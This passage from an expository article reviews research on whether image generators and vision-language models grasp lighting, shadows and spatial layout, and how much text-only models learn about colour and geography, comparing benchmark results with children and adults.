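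Giroux and colleagues therefore measured how much the light's direction changed between the two painted spheres, and compared that with the change between the two real balls. The median discrepancy was 5° or less for 12 of the 16 generators and below 14° for all 16. Z-Image Turbo's was close to zero. The researchers conclude that most of the models infer lighting for the whole scene rather than just matching local colours.

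This test is clever, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. It compares only the size of the angle between the two directions, so both spheres can be wrong as long as they differ by the right amount. Too much variation counts as a positive discrepancy and too little as a negative one, so a generator that was too high in half the pictures and too low in the other half could have a median of zero. A margin of 5° is also not very demanding, since Stable Diffusion 2.0, which the researchers describe as largely lacking this variation, was off by only 7.3°.

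*Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (Küchler, Feiden and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because its experiment covers most of the picture instead of two spots. It uses about a thousand pairs of indoor photographs that differ only in whether a floor lamp is on. The researchers gave six generators one photograph from each pair, with an instruction to switch the lamp on or off, and compared the result with the other photograph.

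To isolate the lamp's effect, they divided the brightness of each point after the edit by its brightness before. If a patch of wall had a light level of 10 and the lamp added 20, the ratio would be 3. A floor in a far corner that went from 10 to 11 would have a ratio of 1.1. For matte surfaces the albedo cancels out, so dark and pale walls count equally. A generator can't know how bright the real bulb was, and some also change the exposure of the whole picture. The researchers corrected for both by rescaling the ratios:

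S(X) = (X − median(X)) / MAD(X)

MAD is the median distance of the ratios from their median, which measures their spread. The error is the average difference between the rescaled ratios for the generated picture and those for the real one, so a perfect edit would score 0.

Nano Banana Pro did best, scoring 0.81 for switching the lamp on and 0.77 for switching it off, while GPT Image 1.5 scored 2.34 and 1.89 (lower is better). The scores leave out the worst fifth of each generator's pictures, to remove cases where it did the wrong task. Every generator was most accurate in the brightest areas, mostly near the lamp, and less accurate where less of the lamp's light arrived. Typical failures included staircase shadows that remained after the lamp was switched off. Küchler and colleagues call the best results remarkably consistent with real physics, and their examples include new shadows and reflections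 in plausible places, which a rule about nearby colours couldn't easily produce.

The results depend a lot on who judges the images. GPT Image 1.5 was last at switching the lamp on, yet it came first in most categories of *PICABench* (2025), where a vision-language model judges whether an edit looks physically right. When Küchler and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro real photographs paired with edits by Flux 2 Max, it picked the photograph as more realistic only 25% of the time.

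### Drawing a shadow and judging one

Vision-language models turn out to be bad at this more generally. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, used 458 scenes with an object whose shadow they could remove or mirror. They asked 21 vision-language models to name the direction of a visible shadow, to work out where a missing shadow should fall, and to choose between a correct picture and one with the object and its shadow mirrored. Three students answered the same questions for a sample of the scenes:

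| Task | Guessing | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a visible shadow's direction (three options) | 33.3% | 81.7% | 88.6% | 93.2% |
| Work out a missing shadow's direction (three options) | 33.3% | 46.4% | 50.8% | 85.7% |
| Choose the correct picture of two | 50.0% | 54.1% | 63.0% | 90.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models the researchers tested in June 2026. Many of the others gave the same answer for almost every picture. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help.

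An image generator, FLUX.1 Kontext, did far better. Morita and colleagues had it add the missing shadow without any hint about its direction. Three people who didn't know the purpose of the pictures judged the shadow's direction correct in 85.9% of scenes. Showing the generator's shadow to vision-language models before they answered raised the average score of the 19 openly available ones from 35.6% to 58.9%. A shadow in a random direction left the answers at chance, so the improvement depended on the information the generator supplied.

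Morita and colleagues attribute the gap to training. Vision-language models are scored only on their words, whereas a generator that puts a shadow on the wrong side gets a large patch of pixels wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of model also differ in design and training data, and nobody has yet trained the same network both ways to check. The test is also coarse, since choosing between left, right and towards the camera is much easier than identifying the direction to within 10°.

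### How well do people notice?

People rarely notice the smaller errors in these pictures. *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes* (Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha, 2001) found that people often fail to see when one object in a scene is lit from a different direction than the others. Giroux and colleagues compare these results with later experiments that tried to find the smallest difference people can detect. With simple computer-rendered shapes, observers did better than chance once the directions differed by about 30°. With photographs of real objects, the threshold was between 30° and 40°.

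By that standard, people would not notice the typical error of almost every generator. Giroux and colleagues suggest that generators have learned to produce lighting that looks right but need not be physically accurate. The thresholds are only a rough guide, because the experiments used different objects and few light directions. They don't conflict with the students' 91% in the shadow test, since mirroring usually turned the shadow by well over 90°.

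People can miss a lighting inconsistency and still be able to tell where the light is. In *Separate and Simultaneous Adjustment of Light Qualities in a Real Scene*, people adjusted a light to match the one in a real scene, and their average settings were within a few degrees of the true direction. Averages hide individual mistakes, but the participants could clearly perceive the light's direction. Te Pas, Pont and colleagues also report in *Perception of object illumination depends on highlights and shadows, not shading* that people can infer it from photographs.

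People seem to miss inconsistent shadows because they don't check the whole scene. According to *Estimating lighting direction in scenes with multiple objects*, people use about the same number of objects to judge the light whether a scene contains 9 or 25, and extra objects don't make them more accurate. A person who looks at two or three of the cubes on Farid's sidewalk has little reason to suspect that the shadows are inconsistent, unless they draw lines connecting the shadows to the cubes.

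People can have a good sense of light and still accept impossible pictures, and the same may be true of a generator that makes them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the people were looking at finished pictures, while the generators had to produce them. Most people would find it hard to paint a sphere with its shading within 12° of the truth.

### Does a bias show a lack of understanding?

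Image generators tend to make side light too frontal, which looks like evidence for the sceptics' view that they only reproduce patterns in their training data. Farid notes that photographers usually keep the light behind them, so the training data probably contain a lot of frontal light, and the generators seem to be repeating it.

But people have a similar bias. A disc that is pale at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, and if you turn the picture upside down, it looks like a dent. Both pictures are ambiguous, because a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below can look identical. People resolve the ambiguity by assuming that light comes from above, which is usually true of the sun and ceiling lamps.

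Experience can shift this assumption about where light comes from. In 2004 Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let people touch such shapes while looking at them, and made what they felt consistent with light from a different direction. People's assumption shifted towards that direction, and the change carried over to another task. Relying on what is usually true is sensible when the evidence is unclear, and it doesn't mean that people have no grasp of light.

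A simple model of such a judgement is

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × usual direction

where w is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the evidence is clearer. If the usual direction is straight ahead, or 0°, and w is 0.56, then light from 45° to the side gives an estimate of about 25°. This is roughly the pull that Giroux and colleagues measured. The bias alone therefore can't show that generators don't work out the light, because a system that did so from unclear evidence would show it too.

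A generator with a habit of painting frontal light could produce the same figures, though. A sensible assumption should lose influence when the evidence is clearer, as in a room with sharp shadows or a visible lamp, while a habit should persist. Giroux and colleagues didn't vary how clear the evidence was, but the largest errors hint at a habit. Light from behind throws shadows towards the camera, where they are easy to see, yet it produced an error of 42°. But it also leaves most of the visible side of the sphere dark, which makes that side harder to paint and to measure.

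The people in the 2004 experiment could also find out that their assumption was wrong by feeling whether a shape was a bump or a dent. The generators produced each sphere without receiving any measurements from the real room.

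## How well do models work out spatial layout, compared with children and adults?

How well the newest vision-language models work out where things are, compared with people, depends heavily on the test. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, AI agents (models that work in many steps and can use software tools) draw an apartment's floor plan from photographs. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has tied the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a perfect plan gets 1. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of intuitive visual reasoning about images and videos, people score 93.1%. The best model on Scale Labs' October leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 55.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%.

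In January 2026, most models did worse than three-year-olds on a set of simple visual puzzles. Those scores are out of date, but the puzzles are still useful because they test spatial skills separately.

### What spatial tests ask for

In a mental rotation test, the test-taker sees two drawings, often of objects built from cubes, and decides whether the second shows the same object from another side or its mirror image. An object and its mirror image have the same parts, so listing the parts doesn't help. Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page describes a test with 1,180 computer-generated questions, some of which also involve folding shapes or imagining how parts move. People get about 82% of them right, so some are hard for adults too.

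The task in a line-following puzzle is to find where one of several tangled lines ends. A person has to remember which way the line was going at each crossing, and one wrong turn usually gives the wrong answer. A model that handled 80% of crossings correctly would get through six of them only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

To combine several views into one layout, a viewer has to recognise the same object from different places. For example, a door at the left end of a kitchen wall is at the right end when seen from the hallway on the other side.

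Other puzzles ask for the number of blocks in a pile when some are out of sight. Suppose cubes fill the corner of a room on a 3 × 3 grid, and the picture shows them from above the opposite corner. The stacks have these heights:

| Row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Front | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top cube of each of the nine stacks is visible. Other cubes hide two more at the bottom of the tallest stack and one at the bottom of each stack of two, so the total is 13. A model that counts only the cubes in view will answer 9. To get 13, it has to work out the height of each stack and assume that no cube is floating.

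### Floor plans from photographs

In Blueprint-Bench 2, each agent works through 50 apartments, with about 20 indoor photographs of each. The scoring treats a floor plan as a network of rooms joined by doorways. Half the score is the Jaccard similarity between the agent's network and the real one:

J = connections in both plans / connections in at least one plan

Suppose the hall of an apartment has doors to the kitchen, bedroom, bathroom and living room. An agent gets the first three right but connects the living room to the kitchen instead of the hall. Three connections appear in both the actual plan and the agent's plan, and five appear in at least one, so J is 3/5, or 0.6. Another 20% of the score compares how many doors each room has. The number of rooms and the overall density of connections count for 10% each, and the number of doors and the plan's orientation count for 5% each.

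Top scores have risen quickly since Andon Labs released the test in May. The leading model then was GPT-5.5, which scores 0.362. Five models now score above 0.4, including GPT-6 Astra at 0.497 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.419.

The tie with people is uncertain, however, because the human score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. The scoring is also lenient about geometry. Agents have to show the relative sizes of rooms, but none of the six measures checks those sizes. A mirror image of the correct plan gets full marks, even though it reverses every left and right turn.

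Agents can also keep notes from one apartment to the next, and according to Andon Labs the best ones build up knowledge of typical layouts. People use such knowledge too, but an agent that has learned that bathrooms often open off a hall can get some connections right without matching any doors between photographs. It would be useful to compare the agents' scores with the score of a typical floor plan drawn without using the photographs, which would probably be well above random guessing.

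People lead by nearly 38 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense, far more than the margin of error of about 4 points on the models' scores. Scale Labs' policy is to list a model only the first time its developer encounters the questions, which should limit training on the test. But the test covers visual reasoning in general, so spatial reasoning may explain only part of the gap.

### Puzzles that children can solve

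*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 388 puzzles based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model when the test came out in January, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Several of the spatial tasks had much larger gaps:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
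|---|---|---|---|
| Count blocks, some of them hidden | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Follow lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Solve a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Predict the result of folding paper | 95.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Choose the view from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Chen and colleagues compared models with children on only 20 of the puzzles. The children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all came from one school and had a 45-minute lesson to finish. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model that consistently beat the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a difference of about four questions. Three-year-olds may also lose points because they get bored or misunderstand a question, so their score may understate what they can see.

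KidVis, another benchmark from January, similarly found that models did worse than six- and seven-year-olds on simple visual tasks. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 and found that the models did well on vocabulary but were near chance on mental rotation. This is roughly what one would expect from training on captioned pictures, which often involves matching words to pictures but seldom requires mentally rotating an object.

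### What changes when models can use tools

BabyVision scores have risen quickly since January, with and without tools. Qwen, a Chinese developer, reports that Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9% without tools. Its successor of the same size, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.7% without tools and 85.6% when it could write and run code. In July, Kimi (2026), another Chinese developer, reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% with code, a few points below the adults' score.

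Code can enlarge part of a picture, measure it or solve the puzzle outright. For example, a short program can solve a clean drawing of a maze by starting at the entrance and colouring every white pixel it can reach without crossing a line. If the colour reaches an exit, there is a path. The model has to recognise the maze and choose the method, but it doesn't have to follow the path itself.

This worked much less well on realistic pictures. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 17 kinds of puzzle that involve counting, tracing or comparing shapes. They called the test ActiveVision because solving the puzzles requires looking back at the picture repeatedly. A program drew each puzzle as a diagram with a known answer, and an image generator turned the diagram into a realistic scene, such as a tangle of ropes on driftwood. The generator could have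 spoiled some puzzles, but three people averaged 96.1% correct, taking about half a minute per puzzle.

| Model | BabyVision, no tools | BabyVision, with code | ActiveVision, no tools | ActiveVision, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5% | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 83.6% | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 81.2% | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% | – | – |
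| Adults | 94.1% | – | 96.1% | – |

Without tools, GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, but it got nothing right on 11 of the 17 kinds of puzzle. Without extended reasoning, it got 2.4% of the questions right, whether or not it had the pictures.

With tools, the agents improved most at comparing shapes and least at tracing paths. Shadows and textures often made the code fail. In one hedge maze, the code classified a shaded hedge as a corridor and returned a route that didn't exist. The agent accepted the route even though it had a picture of it, and a person would have noticed the error at a glance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tools still depend on the ability they are supposed to replace, because someone has to check their output by looking.

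Fable 5 with code scored 90.5% on one test and 50.6% on the other. Clean drawings probably account for part of the difference. BabyVision's puzzles have been public since January, so developers may also have trained their models on similar ones. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 such examples to study how training on them affects models.

Whether a score achieved with tools counts as understanding depends on what "understanding" means. If it means getting new cases right, the score counts, because the code is part of the system. If it means having the layout as an internal variable, solving a maze with a program that colours in pixels is very weak evidence of understanding.

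### Do models lose the details?

A model can fail a spatial puzzle because it can't make out the picture. In *ResVision*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much visual detail survives in Qwen3.8. Its vision encoder turns each square of 32 × 32 pixels into one visual token, the unit the language model receives. The researchers trained a linear probe to reconstruct the picture from these tokens. The probe could recover a repeating pattern reasonably well only if each repetition was at least about 42 pixels wide. Most finer detail was lost, at least to this simple probe.

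Enlarging a picture adds no information, but it spreads each detail over more tokens. When the researchers enlarged pictures according to how fine their details were, BabyVision scores rose by 10 to 24 points on all four models they tested. Kimi K3 gained 19 points and reached 74% without any tools. A large part of the gap on BabyVision was therefore due to how models take in pictures.

The same treatment had little effect on six other tests of spatial reasoning, where scores changed by anything from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 4.8. Lost detail seems to matter a lot for seeing thin lines and small differences between shapes, but much less for working out a layout.

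A model can also fail to use information that its encoder has preserved. In another experiment from *ResVision*, each picture showed 6 to 20 shapes in a row across a strip ten tokens wide. A linear probe could read the number of shapes from the tokens every time. The language model nearly always answered correctly when there were fewer shapes than tokens, but it was right only 27% of the time with ten shapes and always wrong with 12 or more. Its attention tended to move about one token for each shape it counted, which doesn't work when two shapes share a token.

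When a model zooms in, it also has to work out where the close-up belongs in the whole picture. This is a problem because the encoder processes the close-up as a separate picture, with positions that start again from its own corner. Using 50 BabyVision pictures, the researchers cut out areas one-eighth as wide and high as the original and tried to match a patch in each to the same patch in the whole picture. The patch's tokens had changed so much that only 28% of the matches succeeded. The model's BabyVision score rose when it received the whole picture again with each close-up, with a box marking where the close-up came from. With this method and the enlarged pictures together, Kimi K3 scored 80.8%, compared with 59.4% for an earlier zooming method. So some failures at joining views may come from the way models receive the pictures.

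### Is the problem that models answer in words?

Chen and colleagues blame the failures largely on language. In one of their puzzles, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described the cup's line as curving down the left side, running along the bottom and going up to the green bin. The line actually led to the blue bin, but the model had switched to a different line at a crossing. "Curves down" fits many lines in a tangle, so a model that reasons from such descriptions can easily lose track of the one it is following.

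If words were the main obstacle, a model that answers by drawing should do better. The drawing version of BabyVision tests this with 280 of the puzzles. An image generator has to mark the answer on the picture, for example by tracing a path or circling a difference. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compares the marked picture with a correct drawing. Its verdicts agreed with people's in 96% of cases.

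The generators did badly. Nano Banana Pro scored 18.3%, GPT Image 1.5 scored 9.8% and Qwen-Image-Edit scored 4.8%. None of them solved a maze or correctly connected a set of lines in any of three attempts. They did better at marking differences between pictures, but Nano Banana Pro's 35.4% was still well below Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 56.3% on the version answered in words.

This makes it unlikely that words alone explain the failures, though the comparison is imperfect. The generators are different models from the ones that answered in words, the two versions don't contain exactly the same puzzles, and no people took the drawing version. A generator may also encode the route through a maze but fail to draw a thin line along it. Researchers could test this by probing the generator's internal activity for the route, or by asking it only to colour the correct exit.

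In Morita and colleagues' shadow test, the generator that drew its answers did far better than the models that answered in words. But generators learn from photographs, which contain many more examples of shadows than of paths traced through mazes. The answer format seems to matter mostly when the model has already learned the skill.

Language doesn't fully explain the ActiveVision results either. In three of its puzzle types, the answer is an ordered list of what a path passes or crosses. On these puzzles, models without tools mostly went wrong within the first one or two steps, and none got a whole list right. If the models had been following the lines and occasionally taking a wrong turn, more of their answers should have started correctly. Longer reasoning in words helped only a little. GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4% to 10.6% as the cost per puzzle went up almost a hundredfold.

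### Falling back on the typical case

One picture in *ResVision* shows a shoe with four white stripes. A model counted three, the number on a normal Adidas shoe. *ResVision* attributes the error to the picture's size, because the stripes covered only two tokens and the model counted four once the picture was four times as wide. But unclear detail doesn't explain why the wrong answer was three. The model probably fell back on what shoes usually look like when it couldn't see the stripes clearly, much as people assume that light comes from above.

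If so, making the details clearer should reduce such mistakes. On VLMsAreBiased, the test that includes the shoe picture, enlarging the pictures raised two models' scores by 13 and 16 points, but the other two models' scores by less than 3. Kimi K3 still got fewer than half the questions right. So either its expectations sometimes override details it can see, or enlarging the pictures didn't make the details clear enough.

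Models also seem to have a default answer for comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues asked which parts of two pictures differed, GPT-5.5 answered "none" for almost every pair at its three highest reasoning settings, and the other models also missed most of the differences. A model that gives typical answers can seem competent on a test of mostly typical cases, which is one reason to be cautious about results on floor plans of ordinary apartments.

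### Do models lack a representation of space?

The low scores on mental rotation and hidden blocks are the best evidence in these tests that some models had no usable representation of the layout. Blocks in such puzzles are usually large enough to see, so loss of visual detail explains these errors less convincingly than it explains errors with thin lines. Knowing typical arrangements wouldn't help a model much, because a pile of blocks can have almost any shape.

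But a wrong answer doesn't show that the representation is missing. With the row of shapes, a model that always gave the wrong number had the right number in its visual tokens. Researchers could look for the heights of the stacks in the same way, then change the model's internal representation of one height and see whether its count changes to match. Experiments of this kind found a representation of depth inside an image generator, but none of these spatial tests includes one for layout.

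## How much can be learned about light and space from text alone?

The models in the spatial tests had learned from both pictures and words, so their scores can't show what each contributed. Anything a text-only language model has learned about the colour of plums or the distance from Paris to Lyon came from language, so testing one is a way to find out how much can be learned from text alone.

The test is imperfect because text contains more than descriptions. Web pages give colours as numerical codes, such as #FF0000 for red, and places as latitudes and longitudes. Sighted people also wrote nearly all of the text, so a text-only model learns indirectly from what people have seen.

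### How word statistics can contain a colour circle

Suppose a program counts how often two colour words occur close together in a large body of text. It divides each count by the number it would expect if the words were scattered at random, so a ratio of 3 means that two words occur together three times as often as chance predicts. Here are some invented ratios for six colours in alphabetical order:

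| | Blue | Green | Orange | Purple | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | – | 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 3 | – | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Orange | 1/3 | 1 | – | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Purple | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 | 1/3 |
| Red | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 3 | – | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | – |

A program can recover the order of a painter's colour wheel from text without any information about what the words mean. If it links each colour word to the two others that appear with it most often, the links form a closed ring from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red.

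The other ratios fit as well. If the six words sit at the corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1, pairs with a ratio of 3 are 1 apart, pairs with a ratio of 1 are 1.73 apart, and pairs with a ratio of 1/3 are 2 apart. A straight line wouldn't work, because red and purple would be at opposite ends even though they often occur together.

Simple language models called word embeddings do something similar. They give each word a list of numbers based on which other words occur near it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that a circle appears in these numbers when the ratios depend only on how far apart two words are around a ring. If there are n evenly spaced words and the ratios fall steadily with distance, the two most important coordinates of word j are

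r·cos(360° × j/n) and r·sin(360° × j/n)

These describe a point on a circle of radius r, and r is larger when the pattern in the text is stronger. With six colours, each word is 60° from the next.

In real text, people often mention red and green together because of traffic lights, even though the two are opposites on the colour wheel. An experiment with the months of the year suggests why such pairings needn't stop colours from forming a circle. Karkada and colleagues removed all the co-occurrences between months from the statistics for English Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. A handful of seasonal words was enough to supply the information. "Ski", for instance, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Words like "tomato" and "ocean" could plausibly supply similar information about colours.

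Word statistics also contain some geography, since writers tend to mention neighbouring American states together. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) recovered a rough map of the night sky from four old astronomy books totalling only about 131,000 tokens. The median star or other object was about 47° from its true direction, a large error but clearly better than chance.

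### Colours and maps inside language models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues looked for the structure of colour in three text-only models, including Google's BERT. They compared the models' internal activity for 18 common colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

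They ranked all the pairs of colours by similarity, once using the model and once using CIELAB. They then used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the rankings agreed. BERT's best layer scored 0.26 when the words came in ordinary sentences, compared with 0.17 for simple co-occurrence counts. A score of 0.26 means that BERT's activity and CIELAB match on which of two pairs of colours is more alike about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

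A linear probe seemed to do much better, but probably in large part because of the set-up. It explained 74 percentage points more of the variation in colour than it did with the colours shuffled. The probe's input for each colour sample was an average over the words that 51 people had used for it, so similar samples had similar inputs whatever the model had learned. Co-occurrence counts did almost as well as BERT on this measure, at 72 points.

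The match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones, and worse for colour words that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army". Both findings make sense if the information comes from how people use the words.

Newer models show the circle more directly. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) used an OpenAI model to turn English colour names into lists of numbers. The names formed a bent loop in the order of the colour wheel, though the researchers had first removed pale colours, names taken from things like fruit, and some outliers.

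The overall match with human colour vision is still weak. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested five text-only models on descriptions that people had written for particular colours. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement with CIELAB, a colour space based on human vision, peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and fell to 0.08 to 0.17 by the last layer. In three of the models, agreement was highest in the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them, which is what one would expect if the structure comes mostly from simple word statistics.

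Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched CIELAB three to four times as well as those without one, such as "dull teal". A linear probe also sorted descriptions into warm and cool colours with up to 96.7% accuracy, but this doesn't require much colour geometry, because a probe that detected the word "red" would get many of them right.

The best-known early result on places is from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023). In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, they gave Llama-2, a text-only model, the names of 39,585 places around the world and trained a linear probe to read each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. The probe explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it hadn't seen. The figure was 86% for places in the United States but only 36% for places in New York City, many of which are obscure.

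A probe could produce such a map even if the model had only learned which country each place is in, because the probe could learn the countries' positions during its own training. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Guessing would give 50%. The error rose from 7% to 16% when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. When they left out a borough of New York, the error was 43%, so there was little sign that the model had learned a street map.

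One of the tests Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed for a world model is that a simple function must not be able to read the variable from the input. These results partly fail that test because word statistics already contain a rough map, so Llama-2 may have inferred little of the geography itself. Coming from the text doesn't make the map less accurate.

### Where text falls short

Colours and places are favourable cases because people write about them so much. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of knowledge in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the results with ratings from thousands of people. Seven scales were non-sensory, such as how exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling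 it, and five concerned movements of body parts.

People don't fully agree with each other on such ratings, so the researchers used the agreement between individual people as the standard. The table shows on how many scales they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other:

| Model | Trained on images? | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
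|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models met the standard in 16 of 28 non-sensory comparisons, 4 of 24 sensory ones and 2 of 20 motor ones. Xu and colleagues found that the models trained on images were closer to people on touch and on scales related to vision, including how easy something is to picture, which suggests that training on images closes part of the gap. But all six successes on sensory and motor scales were GPT-4's, and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images. Gemini was also trained on images, and it met the standard on none of the sensory or motor scales.

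Comparing models that are otherwise alike should give a clearer answer. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared two sizes of Meta's Llama with the vision models Meta had built from them. On text-only questions, the vision models scored 77.5% and 85.5%, compared with 68.0% and 78.8% for the text-only versions. The advantage was largest on questions about concrete things. This is not strong evidence that training on images helps a model with text, because Meta said when it released the vision models in 2024 that it had left the language model's parameters unchanged. If so, both versions should answer a text question in much the same way, and some other difference between them may explain the gain.

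Ratings can also make models look more like people than they are. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". People listed emotions and other internal states more often than models did, while models relied more on word associations. The highest correlation between a model and people was 0.38, compared with more than 0.9 between groups of people. When the models rated words on given scales, the best model's correlation with people was within about 0.1 of the correlation between people. So models have some of this information when asked for it, but they don't draw on it as people do.

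### Does reading help a model learn to see?

Text may also prepare a model to learn from images later. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then connected each one to a vision encoder and trained it on captioned pictures and questions. They report more than 100 such experiments. Because the later training was the same, the researchers could trace differences in the models' answers about pictures to the text used in their initial training.

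Text that describes how things look helped, but a small amount was enough. Code, mathematics and scientific reasoning helped more, and scores kept rising until these made up about 75% of the total. The best mixture had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. Han and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned from text carries over to pictures, while perception, such as reading a label or spotting a small object, depends more on the vision encoder and the later training with images.

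The first part makes sense for spatial puzzles. A program with nested loops has parts inside other parts, like a drawer in a desk in a room, and a model that can keep track of one may find the other easier. But the effects were small. In a final test with two larger models, the one that had read more reasoning and less visual description averaged 38.6% on questions about pictures, and the other averaged 37.3%. On the tests that included spatial layout and counting, their scores were nearly equal, at 46.6% and 46.3%. Most of the gain came from general questions about pictures and from reading text and charts, where reasoning should help less according to the theory.

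All these models saw images before the test, so the results show how text prepares a model for seeing. Han and colleagues cite earlier work on models that never see images, in which language models wrote programs that draw scenes. Researchers trained vision models on those drawings, which then worked on real photographs. The language models must therefore have learned a fair amount about how things are arranged.

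### Do text and pictures lead to the same structure?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to explain such results. Photographs and sentences both come from the same world. The hypothesis predicts that as models get larger and learn from more varied data, their internal representations will converge on one statistical model of that world, whether they learn from text or images.

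One way to measure this uses captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers use a vision model's activity to find the 20 most similar pictures and a language model's activity to find the 20 most similar captions. If five of those captions belong to pictures the vision model also picked, the score is 5/20, or 0.25. Han and colleagues found that this score generally rose as they added reasoning text to the language model's training data, but fell when the data contained only reasoning text.

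A more striking test is to match words to pictures without any captions. Suppose a vision model has sorted photographs into ten groups and a language model has ten words. If two groups are close together and far from a third, the two might be cats and dogs and the third trucks, because "cat" and "dog" are also close together and far from "truck". A computer can try all 3.6 million ways of pairing the groups with the words and keep the one in which the distances agree best. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes such an experiment, which at best matched all ten categories correctly. A version designed for larger problems classified 51.1% of photographs correctly, compared with 10% by guessing.

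Children could in principle use the same information. In another experiment that Ramidi and Scharp review, a simulated learner had to match two new words with two new pictures by comparing them with concepts it already had. When it had about 21 concepts, it matched them correctly about 80% of the time.

The evidence from colour is much less favourable. Loyola and colleagues compared the structure of colour descriptions across languages on the same scale they used for CIELAB. In the first layer, agreement between languages was between 0.60 and 0.71, far above any model's agreement with colour vision. Some of this may come from similar spellings, but the models seem to converge more on how people talk about colours than on how colours look. Language may distort the result even with images. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes hues that form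 a circle inside such models, but with the shades that English speakers call "green" bunched together.

The models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested resembled each other much more than they resembled people, perhaps because the models were trained on many of the same texts.

Ramidi and Scharp accept the shared structure but deny that it must reflect some fundamental level of reality. It could come from the methods that produce the representations, or from human brains and surroundings. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, so photographs and text have a common source besides the world itself. This seems right. The matching experiments are good evidence that text and pictures share a coarse structure, enough to tell cats from trucks, but little evidence that they share a structure for shades of blue. Even a shared structure may not be enough for a word to refer to anything.

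### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosophers John Locke and David Hume considered a similar question about people. They doubted that someone born blind could properly understand colour.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted adults knew about how animals look. Twenty people blind from birth ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. They agreed substantially with sighted people on everything except colour.

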